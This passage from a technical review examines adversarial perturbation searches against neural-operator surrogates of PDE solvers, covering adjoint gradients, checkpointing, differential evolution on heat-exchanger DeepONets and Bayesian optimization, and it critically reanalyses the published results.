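Sun compared these directions on Burgers' equation, using 25 inputs for each of six trained surrogates. The finished perturbation was on average 39 degrees from g and 75 degrees from v₁. Two random directions on a grid of 1,024 points would be almost 90 degrees apart, so v₁ has some relevance. In a separate test, on 25 inputs for each of a slightly different set of six surrogates, the correlation between ‖g‖ and the damage done by a full search was 0.997 at ε = 0.005 but only 0.60 at ε = 0.4. For Navier–Stokes, the correlation fell from 0.90 at ε = 8 to 0.63 at ε = 64. For Darcy flow, where the smallest possible change is a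 jump of 9, it was never much above 0.6. Ranking inputs by the norm takes little compute and works when the budget is small and continuous, but it can't replace the full search when the budget is large.

### Getting a gradient from the solver

The gradient g has two parts. Backpropagation through the network gives DFᵀe, while DGᵀe requires a backward computation through the solver. That computation gives this product without forming the full matrix DG, which would take 16 GiB for a 256 × 256 field.

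*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to compute gradients through a solver. Automatic differentiation treats the solver as a long chain of simple operations and applies the chain rule to them from last to first. An adjoint method instead derives a second set of equations from the original ones and solves them to get the gradient. Engineers have used such sensitivity methods in optimal design and control since the 1960s. *Enabling user-driven Checkpointing strategies in Reverse-mode Automatic Differentiation* stresses a major advantage of both approaches, which is that the amount of computation needed for the gradient does not depend on the number of inputs.

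Darcy flow shows how this is possible. On a grid, the equation becomes a linear system A(a)u = b, where the symmetric matrix A depends on the permeability a. Changing cell i changes the solution by −A⁻¹(∂A/∂aᵢ)u per unit of change. Computing this for every cell would take thousands of solves. The adjoint method solves Aλ = e once, and then

(DGᵀe)ᵢ = −λᵀ(∂A/∂aᵢ)u

gives the answer for each cell by simple multiplication. One extra solve thus covers all 7,225 cells of Sun's 85 × 85 grid. The forward solve took 0.0095 seconds and the backward computation 0.0198.

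Time-dependent equations are harder. If the solver computes each state from the one before, zₙ₊₁ = Φ(zₙ), the backward computation starts with e at the final time and repeats

z̄ₙ = DΦ(zₙ)ᵀ z̄ₙ₊₁

until z̄₀ = DGᵀe. For a nonlinear equation, DΦ(zₙ) depends on the state zₙ, so the computation needs every state of the forward run, in reverse order. An ordinary forward run can discard each state once it has the next.

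Differentiating Sun's Navier–Stokes solver needed 32 GiB of memory, compared with 46 MiB to run it forward. The solver takes 4,000 steps on a 256 × 256 grid. Storing one copy of every state takes about 1 GiB, and the intermediate results inside each step take far more. A 256 × 256 × 256 grid would need about 250 GiB for the states alone.

Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the states. The backward computation recovers the others by rerunning the solver from the nearest stored state. With N time steps and K evenly spaced checkpoints, the program holds about K checkpoints plus the N/K states of one segment, and this total is smallest when K = √N. For 4,000 steps, this suggests segments of about 63 steps. Sun found segments of 20 fastest, because real memory use and GPU overhead don't follow the formula.

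Checkpointing adds little time. For one Navier–Stokes input, it cut the memory for a full search step from 20.7 to 5.3 GiB and lengthened the step from 7.2 to 8.3 seconds. On a GPU with 32 GB, a 50-step search took seven minutes for one input, or twelve minutes for six at once. In a test on Burgers' equation, the gradients with and without checkpointing were identical.

According to *Optimal Checkpointing for Adjoint Multistage Time-Stepping Schemes* (2021), the Revolve library implements an algorithm that minimizes recomputation for a given amount of storage, but many adjoint codes use inferior checkpointing schedules or none because good ones are hard to implement.

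### When the solver only runs forward

Some solvers can't run inside a framework such as JAX or PyTorch but come with their own adjoint code, which is enough to compute the full gradient. At each step, the searcher holds the prediction û = F(x+δ) fixed and uses the adjoint code to differentiate ½‖G(z) − û‖² with respect to the solver's input z, at z = x + δ. The result is −DGᵀe, and adding the network's term DFᵀe gives g. Sun warns that the adjoint code must provide gradients for the input under attack. Code written to optimize a few design parameters may not provide them for a whole initial field.

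If there is no adjoint, one can estimate the slope of the error along a few random directions, using two solver runs per direction. This takes far fewer runs than perturbing each grid value in turn, but the estimate is noisy. Sun mentions the idea without testing it.

Another option is to search for inputs with the surrogate's gradient and use the solver only to check them. *A PDE-theory-guided neural operator and the long-time relaxation* (2026) did this for a two-dimensional fluid driven by temperature differences. The network evaluates an initial state in milliseconds, while the solver takes 10.2 seconds. The paper used gradient ascent through the network to search for initial states that would greatly change the flow's horizontal average, then checked every candidate with the solver. In the solver, the best candidate changed the average 4.4 times as much as the largest change in 2,000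 test runs.

That search targeted extreme solutions, and its objective did not reward surrogate error. When used to find failures, such a method may spend steps on inputs where the surrogate is right, as may any search that leaves out the solver's response. The solver runs at least keep those inputs from being mistaken for failures. Black-box methods such as differential evolution and Bayesian optimization avoid this problem without gradients, by directly using the error measured against the solver.

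### The first attack on Fourier neural operators

Adesoji and Chen (2022) ran 10 PGD steps of size ε/10, with 10 restarts, and let each grid value change by at most ε. They tried values of ε from 0.01 to 5 and averaged the mean squared error over 100 random test inputs for each equation. They report in their abstract that robustness "degrades rapidly", particularly for Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes, though the details are less clear.

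| Equation | Reference for the perturbed input | Growth of the error, in the results | Growth, in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | solution for the nearest of 5,000 random fields | about 80% faster than ε | somewhat quadratic |
| Darcy | solution for the nearest of 10,000 random fields | about 50% faster than ε | somewhat quadratic |
| Navier–Stokes | solution for the perturbed input itself | about 40% slower than ε | seemingly cubic |

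The two descriptions of Navier–Stokes contradict each other. If the percentages refer to exponents, the error grows as ε to the power 1.8, 1.5 and 0.6. The first two are roughly compatible with "somewhat quadratic", but 0.6 is far from cubic. The results section also describes the Navier–Stokes surrogate as more resistant to perturbation, while the abstract singles it out as fragile.

For Burgers and Darcy flow, the larger problem is that the reference solution is computed for a stand-in field rather than the perturbed input. Adesoji and Chen concede that even 10,000 random fields may be too few to match the perturbed Darcy inputs. If the stand-in stays the same while the perturbed input moves away from it, even a perfect surrogate will appear to have an error that grows in proportion to ε and a squared error that grows in proportion to ε². They also retrain the FNO on the stand-in fields,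 so it is unclear whether they tested the same surrogate at every budget.

Even quadratic growth would not be alarming, because in the expansion of ½‖e + Jh‖² the squared error grows in proportion to the budget at first and then with its square, even if the surrogate's local response J does not get worse. The largest budgets are also doubtful. If Adesoji and Chen measured ε in the original units of permeability, a change of 5 could turn a permeability of 3 into −2, which has no physical meaning.

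The study showed how to run PGD on an FNO and why the reference for the perturbed input matters, but its figures for Burgers and Darcy flow do not reliably measure surrogate error. The Navier–Stokes figures use a proper reference, but they don't support a claim of rapid growth unless the results section is wrong.

### What searches with the full gradient found

In Sun's most striking example, a solver-referenced search on a Navier–Stokes input raised the surrogate's error from 34.8 to 263.9, a factor of 7.6. These are L2 norms over 65,536 grid points, so the typical error at a point rose from 0.14 to 1.03. The perturbation budget was ε = 32. Sun's recipe for the initial fields gives a typical norm of about 67, so the perturbation may be nearly half as large as the field it alters. The example therefore shows that the surrogate fails on a substantially different flow, but leaves open whether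 an imperceptible perturbation could ruin the forecast.

How quickly the error grows with the budget also depends on the equation. Sun describes the growth as an approximate power law, with the increase proportional to εᵃ for some fixed a, or to Kᵃ for switched cells. The reported averages deviate from this law in two ways. For Burgers' equation, doubling ε from 0.125 to 0.25 multiplies the increase in squared error by 2.4, and doubling it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies it by 3.6. The expansion predicts this rise in the factor, since purely linear growth would give 2 and purely quadratic growth 4.

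For Navier–Stokes, the growth slows as ε increases. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 multiplies the increase by 2.5, but doubling it from 32 to 64 multiplies it by only 1.4, so a power law fitted to one range of budgets is unreliable for another. The slowdown is likely because once the predicted and true flows have little in common, further perturbation can't push them much further apart. The slow growth that Adesoji and Chen measured for Navier–Stokes, with budgets up to 5 at every grid point, could have the same cause.

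The solver-referenced perturbations for Burgers' equation and Navier–Stokes also contain visibly shorter waves than those from the other objectives. According to Sun, the FNO and the solver have almost the same local sensitivity to long waves, so their responses to these waves cancel in DF − DG, and mostly shorter waves remain. At ν = 10⁻², the eight most sensitive input directions of the surrogate and the solver span nearly the same space (similarity 0.999, where 1 means identical), but the similarity between the surrogate's directions and the directions to which the error is most sensitive is only 0.088.

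The error's strongest direction has a singular value of 0.037, and the next seven all have 0.031, so no single wave stands out and many short waves do about equally little harm. These errors plausibly come from the FNO's pointwise matrix W, which lets short waves bypass the Fourier cutoff. At ν = 10⁻³ the largest singular value is 0.87, so the problem is more serious. But the three strongest error directions there consist mainly of long waves, and only the fourth has clearly shorter ones.

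A failure on short waves matters if the surrogate will receive inputs that contain them. Sensor noise contains short waves, but the smooth random fields used for training contain few. To test only smooth inputs, a searcher can build the perturbation from a limited set of modes, as Huang and colleagues do, or fix the total energy in each band of wavelengths, as *A PDE-theory-guided neural operator and the long-time relaxation* does.

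The DeepONet results come from a much smaller experiment, since Sun's L2 runs with ε = 8 and 100 steps cover only two inputs. The output-change search did worse there than the solver-referenced one, even though the surrogate and the error have nearly the same most sensitive direction. The sign of the perturbation may explain this. Near the original input, δ and −δ change the prediction by the same amount, so the output-change objective scores them nearly equally. But if one of them increases an existing error, the other at first reduces it. The gradient Jᵀe distinguishes between them because it includes the current error e. Two inputs are too few to confirm this explanation or to compare DeepONets with FNOs in general.

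### Gradual steps or replacement

Standard PGD adds each step to the existing perturbation. Sun also tried replacing the perturbation at every step with a new one of full size, δ = εg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient at the current perturbed input. If the gradient were the same everywhere within the budget, the first replacement would be the best possible perturbation.

On Burgers' equation, replacement reached a large error within a few steps, while the gradual search was still moving outward. Given enough steps, the gradual search usually caught up, and in a few settings it ended with a slightly higher error. Replacement also did well on Darcy flow, where it redraws the whole set of switched cells. It failed on Navier–Stokes, where it reached a mean error of 85 on three test inputs, against 255 for gradual steps. On two more inputs, the figures were 115 and 337.

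To find out why, Sun took the final perturbations from the two methods and measured the true error at points along an arc of fixed perturbation size between them. For Burgers' equation, the error at all 17 points was above 95% of the lower endpoint's. Both methods had ended in the same broad region of large error, so a large jump was unlikely to miss it. For Navier–Stokes, only one of nine points reached 95% of the error that the gradual search had found. The region of large error was narrow, and the replacement search kept jumping out of it. After first using its full budget, the replacement search lost an average of 51 in error, while the gradual search gained another 43.

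The Navier–Stokes comparison covers only five inputs, but a threefold difference between methods is large enough to affect how readers should interpret any reported worst case. Both methods used the same surrogate, solver, objective and budget, yet someone who tried only replacement would have judged this surrogate far more robust than it is.

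## Evolutionary search using only the surrogate's outputs

Differential evolution (DE) is a common choice when the searcher cannot compute the surrogate's gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, makes new ones by adding scaled differences between existing candidates to other candidates, and keeps the ones that score higher. Since it needs only the scores, it can also handle choices that have no gradient, such as which inputs to change.

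DE therefore suits sparse perturbations, which change at most k of the inputs. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used it on image classifiers with k = 1 in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. By changing one pixel in each image, they pushed 68% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 16% of the larger images in ImageNet into at least one wrong class.

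Roy and colleagues adapted this method to their heat-exchanger surrogates. Changing one pixel hardly ever changes what a photograph shows, but one of the heat exchanger's 102 inputs is the fluid's inlet speed, and changing that changes the flow itself. Most of the difficulties with their results come from this difference.

### How the search works

Each candidate consists of k pairs, each containing an index and a value. The index selects one of the 102 inputs, and the value replaces that input's current value. Index 0 is the inlet velocity, index 1 the inlet temperature, and indices 2 to 101 the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. Values must lie between −1 and 1 in standardized units, where 0 is the training mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

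This limits an input's final value but not the size of its change. For example, an input that starts two standard deviations below its mean can move by three standard deviations.

The search runs as follows:

1. Spread 40k candidates evenly over the allowed indices and values.
2. For each candidate, pick two others at random, a and b, and form the mutant best + r(a − b). Here "best" is the highest-scoring candidate so far, and r is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
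3. Cross the mutant with the old candidate: each number comes from the mutant with some fixed probability, and otherwise from the old candidate.
4. Round each index to a whole number, and clip any index or value that is out of range.
5. Score the result, and let it replace the old candidate if its score is higher.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 150 generations, then fine-tune the values of the winner with a short local search.

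Here is one update for k = 1, with invented numbers. The best candidate is (2.2, 0.70), which sets the heat flux at the first wall point to 0.70. The two random candidates are a = (40.0, 0.90) and b = (42.5, 0.40), and r is 0.8. Their scaled difference is 0.8 × (−2.5, 0.50) = (−2.0, 0.40), and adding it to the best candidate gives the mutant (0.2, 1.10). Rounding and clipping turn the mutant into (0, 1.00), which sets the inlet velocity one standard deviation above its mean, at 4.77 m/s. This new candidate scores 0.24, so it replaces the old candidate, (71, −0.50), which scored 0.08.

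Crossover could have produced the mixture (0, −0.50) instead, but Roy and colleagues set the crossover probability to 1, so their new candidate is always the whole mutant.

The method adjusts its step size automatically because the step size depends on the differences between candidates. These differences are large early on and shrink as the population gathers around a good perturbation.

Arithmetic is less natural on indices than on values. Moving from heat-flux point 40 to point 41 is a small change because the points are neighbors on the wall, but moving from index 2 to index 1 switches from a heat flux to a temperature. Clipping also sends every index that falls outside the range to 0 or 101, so the search tries the inlet velocity and the last heat-flux point more often than it would by chance.

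The search needs about 6,000 predictions with k = 1 and about 60,000 with k = 10, which takes between 30 seconds and five minutes on one GPU. DE could also maximize the true error, but that would require running the solver for every candidate. Roy and colleagues report that their solver takes 45 to 90 minutes per solution on a 16-core processor, so scoring the 6,000 candidates in the k = 1 search would take at least six months.

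### Four surrogates of a heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues trained the surrogates on 1,236 simulations of the exchanger and tested them on another 310. The 1,546 simulations differ in inlet velocity (4 to 5 m/s), inlet temperature (263 to 323 K) and peak heat flux (8,000 to 20,000 W/m²). The surrogates don't predict temperature, so the experiments don't test the paper's warning that attacks can hide hotspots and peak temperatures.

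All four surrogates are relatives of the DeepONet:

- S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat-flux values one after another with a recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each value and passes on only the last version.
- POD-DeepONet replaces the learned trunk with 32 fixed shapes for each field, computed from the training solutions, and learns only how to mix them.
- NOMAD multiplies the branch and trunk outputs and feeds the products to a further network.
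- MIMONet joins the branch and trunk outputs end to end and feeds them to a further network.

An attack succeeds if it changes the prediction by more than 30% of the prediction's original norm. The table gives the success rates on the test cases and the largest change found for each surrogate.

| Surrogate | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 38% |
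| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 48% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 37% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 63% |

S-DeepONet's results differ clearly from those of the other surrogates once the search may change three inputs. Random changes to the same number of inputs rarely succeed, so the search's success depends on which changes it chooses. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation of the success rates was at most 2.8 percentage points.

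Some of these rates may rest on fewer than the stated 310 cases. For S-DeepONet with five inputs, Roy and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that has a lower limit of 95.2%. The same formula gives a lower limit of 98.8% for 310 successes out of 310, and a limit of 95.2% fits about 76 cases.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling*, the same group's follow-up, describes the study's success rates as above 98% across all four architectures. At the 30% threshold, only S-DeepONet with five or more inputs exceeds 98%.

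Which inputs the search picked is as informative as how often it succeeded. When it could change only one, every success on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. For S-DeepONet, 79% did, and the rest changed a heat-flux value. With three inputs, about half of the successes on S-DeepONet changed only heat-flux values, mostly at the far end of the wall. (These shares pool successes at several thresholds between 10% and 40%.)

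### The effective perturbation dimension

To explain the differences between surrogates, Roy and colleagues measure how evenly each one spreads its sensitivity over the inputs. Let sᵢ be the size of the change in the whole predicted field per unit change in input i, which is the norm of column i of the surrogate's derivative DF. The effective perturbation dimension is

d_eff = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²)

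where d is the number of inputs, here 102. It counts, roughly, how many inputs matter. If four inputs have sensitivities 1, 1, 1 and 1, then d_eff = 16/4 = 4. If the sensitivities are 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 36/12 = 3, and if only one of them is nonzero, it is 1.

A low d_eff should help a sparse attack, because a few changes can reach most of the sensitivity. Roy and colleagues prove that the largest sᵢ is at least 1/√d_eff of the combined sensitivity √(Σsᵢ²). In the example with sensitivities 3, 1, 1 and 1, the largest is 0.87 of the combined sensitivity, and the guaranteed minimum is 0.58.

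But d_eff does not depend on the overall size of the sensitivities, so multiplying all of them by ten leaves it unchanged. Roy and colleagues therefore add the mean of the sᵢ as a second factor. The last column below, √(Σsᵢ²), is not in their paper but follows from the other two, because it equals the sum of the sᵢ (102 times their mean) divided by √d_eff.

| Surrogate | d_eff | Mean sensitivity | Implied combined sensitivity |
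|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

POD-DeepONet has the most concentrated sensitivity of the four, yet its success rate barely rises above 25%. Roy and colleagues give two reasons, the first being its low mean sensitivity. This is misleading because the mean is low only as a result of the concentration. POD-DeepONet responds to one input and practically ignores the other 101, so averaging over all 102 gives a small number. Its combined sensitivity is not far below the others', and its concentration in one input fits the results for k = 1, where POD-DeepONet has the highest success rate of the four.

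Their other reason is that every prediction mixes 32 fixed shapes per field, which they think caps how much the prediction can change. The shapes restrict what a wrong prediction can look like but not its size, because the network can mix in any amount of each. In the paper's proof, the change in the predicted field has the same norm as the change in the mixing coefficients, and the resulting bound does not depend on the number of shapes.

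A simpler explanation is that the search runs out of useful inputs. Once the one inlet value that matters is at the end of its allowed range, changing other inputs does nothing. The sensitivities to the heat-flux values are around 10⁻¹², and the search picks among those values almost at random. As the number of changed inputs rises from one to ten, the average change in each field stays the same to within a percentage point.

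### When a correct response counts as a success

The score in all these experiments is the relative change in output, ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖. Roy and colleagues did not rerun the solver on any perturbed input, so the figures of 37% to 63% measure how far the predictions moved. The true solution may have moved as well.

When the search changes the inlet velocity, the correct solution must change too. The simulations cover 4 to 5 m/s, and the search can set the velocity anywhere from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s. If it raises a test case from 4.0 to 4.77 m/s, an increase of 19%, flow speeds throughout the exchanger should rise by roughly the same proportion. Dynamic pressure grows with the square of the speed, so it should rise by about 42%. A surrogate that failed to respond to this change would be badly wrong.

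The single-input results look like such a response. The table shows the average change in each field over the successful attacks; u, v and w are the velocity components.

| Surrogate | Pressure | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 72.6% | 17.3% | 15.4% | 35.0% |
| NOMAD | 71.6% | 17.3% | 15.3% | 34.9% |
| POD-DeepONet | 62.7% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 46.8% |
| S-DeepONet | 61.2% | 14.7% | 13.3% | 45.3% |

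MIMONet and NOMAD have different architectures, but their average changes agree to within about one percentage point in every field. The two networks were trained separately, so they are more likely to have learned how the flow depends on its inlet conditions than to be making nearly the same error. This inference is not proof, because it rests on averages, and those averages cover different test cases for different surrogates. If it is right, the successes should be concentrated among test cases whose inlet velocity starts far from one end of the allowed range, which anyone with the data could check.

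*Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from real solver runs. It appears to use the same 1,546 simulations, since the number of runs, the mesh and the size of the test set all match. Its surrogate is also called MIMONet, but the branches combine by multiplication, so it is not the network that Roy and colleagues attacked. Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues ran 50 new simulations with the inlet velocity, inlet temperature and peak heat flux all about 15% outside the training ranges. The surrogate's average error rose from 0.95% to 1.75%, and the worst case was 3.8%. At least one DeepONet-type surrogate of this exchanger therefore follows changes in the inlet conditions well, even beyond its training data.

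*Beyond Uniform Sampling* describes the March study differently. It says the solver's solution for a perturbed input stays close to the original solution "by continuous dependence on data", while the surrogate's prediction diverges. The March paper reports no solver runs that could show this, and continuous dependence alone doesn't keep the change in the solution small. In the follow-up's own experiments, on Burgers' equation, the group scored the attacks against the solver.

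A theorem in the March paper makes the problem with the score explicit. Suppose a surrogate matches the true solution map to within a small error η, and its derivatives match to within Lη for some constant L. Let s be the true solution's sensitivity to its most influential input. Then changing that input by ε moves the surrogate's prediction by at least

εs − εLη − (terms of order ε²)

As the surrogate improves, η goes to zero and the bound approaches εs, apart from the higher-order terms. Roy and colleagues conclude that accurate surrogates are inevitably vulnerable, but even a surrogate with η = 0, which makes no errors, is still vulnerable under the theorem. A useless surrogate that returned the same average flow for every input would pass every test.

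The output change does measure harm if a sensor is faulty, which is one of the causes Roy and colleagues list. But a perfect solver given the same faulty reading would be just as wrong, so replacing the surrogate would not help. They also list mis-set valves, which, unlike a faulty sensor, change the real flow.

### Heat-flux profiles unlike any in training

Changing a heat-flux value raises a different problem. Every heat-flux profile in the training data has the form A sin(πz/H), half of a sine wave with zero flux at both ends, where z is the position along a wall of length H and A is the peak. The profiles differ only in A, so the 102 inputs contain only three independent numbers: inlet velocity, inlet temperature and A.

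Changing the flux value at any single point on the wall therefore produces a profile outside the training family. Roy and colleagues say that their perturbed inputs stay within the convex hull of the training data, meaning that each is a weighted average of training inputs. This cannot be right for the heat flux, because averaging half-sines of different heights only gives another half-sine. Each changed value, taken alone, does lie within the range of flux values found along the wall.

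The mismatch is greatest at the ends of the wall, where the attacks on S-DeepONet cluster. If the 100 points include both ends, the flux in the training simulations is at most 1,270 W/m² at the third-to-last point, at most 630 W/m² at the second-to-last, and always zero at the last. The search can only insert values between 6,285 and 18,891 W/m².

This is an inference from the published tables, which give a single mean and standard deviation for all 100 flux points. If the code standardized each point separately, the inserted values near the ends would be much smaller. The reported results fit the single scaling better, since the average change near the far end reaches about two standard deviations, the distance from zero flux to the mean. However, the tables aren't fully consistent, because half-sines with peaks spread evenly between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m² would have a mean of about 8,900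 W/m², not the published 12,588.

The narrow training family also affects how to interpret d_eff. During training, the 100 flux values always rise and fall together, so the data determine only how the surrogate responds when they all change at once. The network's architecture, random starting weights and other details of training determine how it divides that response among individual points. MIMONet and NOMAD spread it over many points, S-DeepONet puts most of it on the last few, and POD-DeepONet has practically no response. Much of what d_eff measures here is therefore behavior that the training data never constrained. Measuring this behavior is useful, but it reveals little about how the surrogate treats the kind of inputs it was built for.

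It also changes the meaning of an attack on "fewer than 1% of inputs". The inlet velocity is only one of 102 input numbers, but it is also one of only three quantities that differ between simulations.

### The scale of the pressure changes

The reported average changes in pressure of 51% to 73% can't be percentages of the absolute pressure. According to the paper, pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 Pa, so two fields within this range can differ by at most 4%. A 51% change would put the predicted pressures about 50,000 Pa from the original ones, which is more than twelve times the width of the range.

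The overall figures have the same problem. Pressures are around 100,000 and velocities are below 7 in the units used, so pressure would make up almost all of a norm over all four fields. That norm also could not change by 30% unless the predicted pressures were absurd.

Roy and colleagues most likely computed the score on the network's rescaled outputs, in which each field runs from −1 to 1. This too is an inference, because the paper states physical units for the errors on unperturbed inputs but no units for the attack score. Measuring pressure relative to a reference level could have a similar effect.

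A percentage change in the rescaled outputs depends on where the rescaling puts zero. For pressure, zero is the midpoint of the training range, about 100,400 Pa. If the prediction is 0.5 everywhere, or about 101,400 Pa, and the attack lowers it to 0.2, the relative change is 60%, but the pressure has fallen by only 590 Pa, or 0.6%. The same fall from 0.9 would be a 33% change.

A fall of 590 Pa may still be important, since it is 15% of the training range and pressure differences drive the flow. But "60%" does not mean that the predicted pressure is off by more than half. Rescaling also weakens the comparison between the observed velocity changes and the expected 19%, though not the agreement between MIMONet and NOMAD, if both used the same scale.

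### Which failures are probably real

The results for S-DeepONet with altered heat flux are the most likely to be true errors, and POD-DeepONet's accuracy is unexpected evidence for this. POD-DeepONet's predictions barely depend on the heat flux, yet their average error on the test solutions is only 1.5%. Pressure and velocity in these simulations must therefore depend very little on the heat flux, even though its peak varies by a factor of 2.5.

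Increasing the last three flux points from near zero to the maximum the search allows raises the wall average by about 570 W/m², or 6% of a typical profile's average. This is far less than the variation in the training data, so the true flow should barely change unless concentrating heat at one end has a special effect, such as through buoyancy.

Successful attacks on S-DeepONet that changed three inputs, altering only heat-flux values, moved its prediction by 43% on average. The original error was about 1.5%, so if the true solution moved by 5%, the triangle inequality implies that the error after the attack was at least 43 − 1.5 − 5 = 36.5%, on whatever scale the paper used.

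A test of whether attacks transfer between surrogates points the same way. Perturbations made for S-DeepONet passed the 30% threshold on S-DeepONet itself in 83% of cases, but on the other surrogates in only 2% to 6%. The flow has one correct response to each perturbation, so surrogates that respond very differently can't all be right. (Roy and colleagues label this a single-input test. The percentages, however, correspond to 47 attacks, which is the number of three-input successes they found in a separate comparison on 50 test cases.)

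The transfer results for the other three surrogates are not very informative. Perturbations made for MIMONet succeeded only 12.5% of the time on MIMONet itself, but 25% of the time on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet. These percentages suggest that there were only eight attacks, and the paper doesn't explain why perturbations selected because they worked should fail so often on the same network.

Almost all successes against MIMONet and NOMAD with three or more inputs combine a changed inlet value with changed heat-flux values, so part of the change in their outputs is probably correct. But the success rates for both models keep rising as the search changes more flux points, and for NOMAD the average change in u grows from 17% with one input to 31% with ten. The inlet velocity alone can't easily explain that increase, so some of it is probably error. POD-DeepONet shows little sign of failure beyond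 its ordinary error.

Even the likely failures show only that S-DeepONet extrapolates badly to heat-flux profiles with a spike near the end of the wall. This matters if each of the 100 values comes from its own sensor, since one bad reading could then produce such a profile. If the plant's software computes the profile from a single measured peak, these inputs can't occur.

Checking whether the surrogate is right under attack would take little computing compared with the original study. Attacks that change only the inlet velocity or temperature may not need any new simulations, because their inputs stay within the three-parameter training family. The 1,546 stored solutions cover that family densely enough to find one with nearly the same conditions. If that solution differs from the solution before the attack by as much as the prediction changed, and in the same way, the surrogate is right.

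Checking the heat-flux attacks does require the solver. Simulating 50 of the successful flux-only perturbations of S-DeepONet would take 38 to 75 hours on one 16-core processor at the speed Roy and colleagues report. Kobayashi and colleagues have already run the same number of extra simulations for their extrapolation test. Running the other three surrogates on the same 50 inputs would take seconds and show which of them also fail there. Both checks should give the errors in pascals and meters per second.

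## Bayesian optimization, and how the three kinds of search compare

Differential evolution needs thousands of evaluations, which is practical only if each one is fast. Bayesian optimization is a black-box method for searches limited to perhaps a hundred evaluations. It uses all the earlier results to choose each new evaluation, so it can maximize the true error, ‖F(x) − G(x)‖, even with a slow solver.

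### Choosing the next solver run

*Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024), a paper on slow simulators, lists two ingredients: a probabilistic model fitted to the runs so far, and an acquisition function that uses this model to pick the next run. (Papers on the method call the probabilistic model a "surrogate" as well. Here it predicts one number, the error, and is separate from the network F.) A search for surrogate errors goes as follows:

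1. Run the solver at a few well-spread inputs and record the surrogate's error at each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these errors.
3. Compute the expected improvement for many candidate inputs. This needs no solver runs.
4. Run the solver at the candidate with the highest expected improvement and record the error there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, and report the largest error measured.

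A Gaussian process treats the errors at different inputs as correlated normal random variables, with a higher correlation for inputs that are closer together. Suppose that, before any runs, the error at every input has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.05, and that the first run measures an error of 0.12. At an input whose error has a correlation of 0.9 with this one, the prediction becomes 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.113, and the standard deviation falls to 0.05 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.022. At a distant input with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 0.057 and the standard deviation is still almost 0.05. With n runs, the same rule becomes

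μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m) and σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

where m and s are the initial mean and standard deviation, y lists the measured errors, K holds the covariances between the runs, and k holds those between x and each run.

The expected improvement is the average amount by which a new run would beat the best error so far, counting a run that fails to beat it as zero:

EI(x) = (μ − best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − best)/σ

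Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. Suppose the largest error so far is 0.12 and there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted error | Chance of beating 0.12 | Average gain if it does | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 34% | 0.033 | 0.0115 |
| B | 0.13 ± 0.005 | 98% | 0.010 | 0.0100 |

The search runs the solver on A next, even though A's predicted error is below the largest error found so far. B would almost certainly exceed that largest error, but only by a little. If A's uncertainty were 0.04 instead of 0.05, its expected improvement would be 0.0079 and the search would choose B.

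Bayesian optimization chooses the next run well only if its uncertainty estimate is accurate. If large errors occur in a region narrower than the spacing between runs, the runs can miss the region and the Gaussian process can still assign a small σ there. A hundred scattered runs could easily miss a region as narrow as the one in Sun's Navier–Stokes tests.

### What each search costs

A single-input differential evolution search makes 6,000 evaluations, which take about 12 seconds on the surrogate at 2 milliseconds each. If each evaluation required one of Roy and colleagues' fluid simulations, which take 45 to 90 minutes, the search would take 187 to 375 days. A hundred of these simulations, chosen by Bayesian optimization, take three to six days.

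That is the time for one search. Roy and colleagues attacked 310 test cases separately, and running the solver a hundred times for each would take about three to five years. With a slow solver, it makes more sense to drop the original input and search the whole operating range once for the largest error. The errors on the 310 test cases could serve as starting data, since their solutions already exist.

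Bayesian optimization slows down as runs accumulate, because the time to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. Fitting 6,000 runs takes about 216,000 times as many operations as fitting 100. This extra computation is hard to justify when the solver is fast. Sun's Burgers solver could handle 6,000 inputs in about 20 seconds, so there is little reason to save solver runs on that problem, and differential evolution can maximize the true error directly.

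### Reducing the number of inputs

Suppose the error varies substantially over half the range of each input. Sampling every combination of halves then takes 2^d runs for d inputs. A hundred runs are enough for six inputs (64 combinations) but not for ten (1,024), and the heat exchanger's 102 inputs have about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations. If most of the inputs barely affect the error, the search needs fewer runs, but it first has to identify the inputs that matter.

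A field on a grid has thousands of values, but a smooth field needs far fewer numbers to describe it. The Karhunen–Loève expansion writes a random field as

x(y) = x̄(y) + √λ₁ ξ₁ φ₁(y) + √λ₂ ξ₂ φ₂(y) + …

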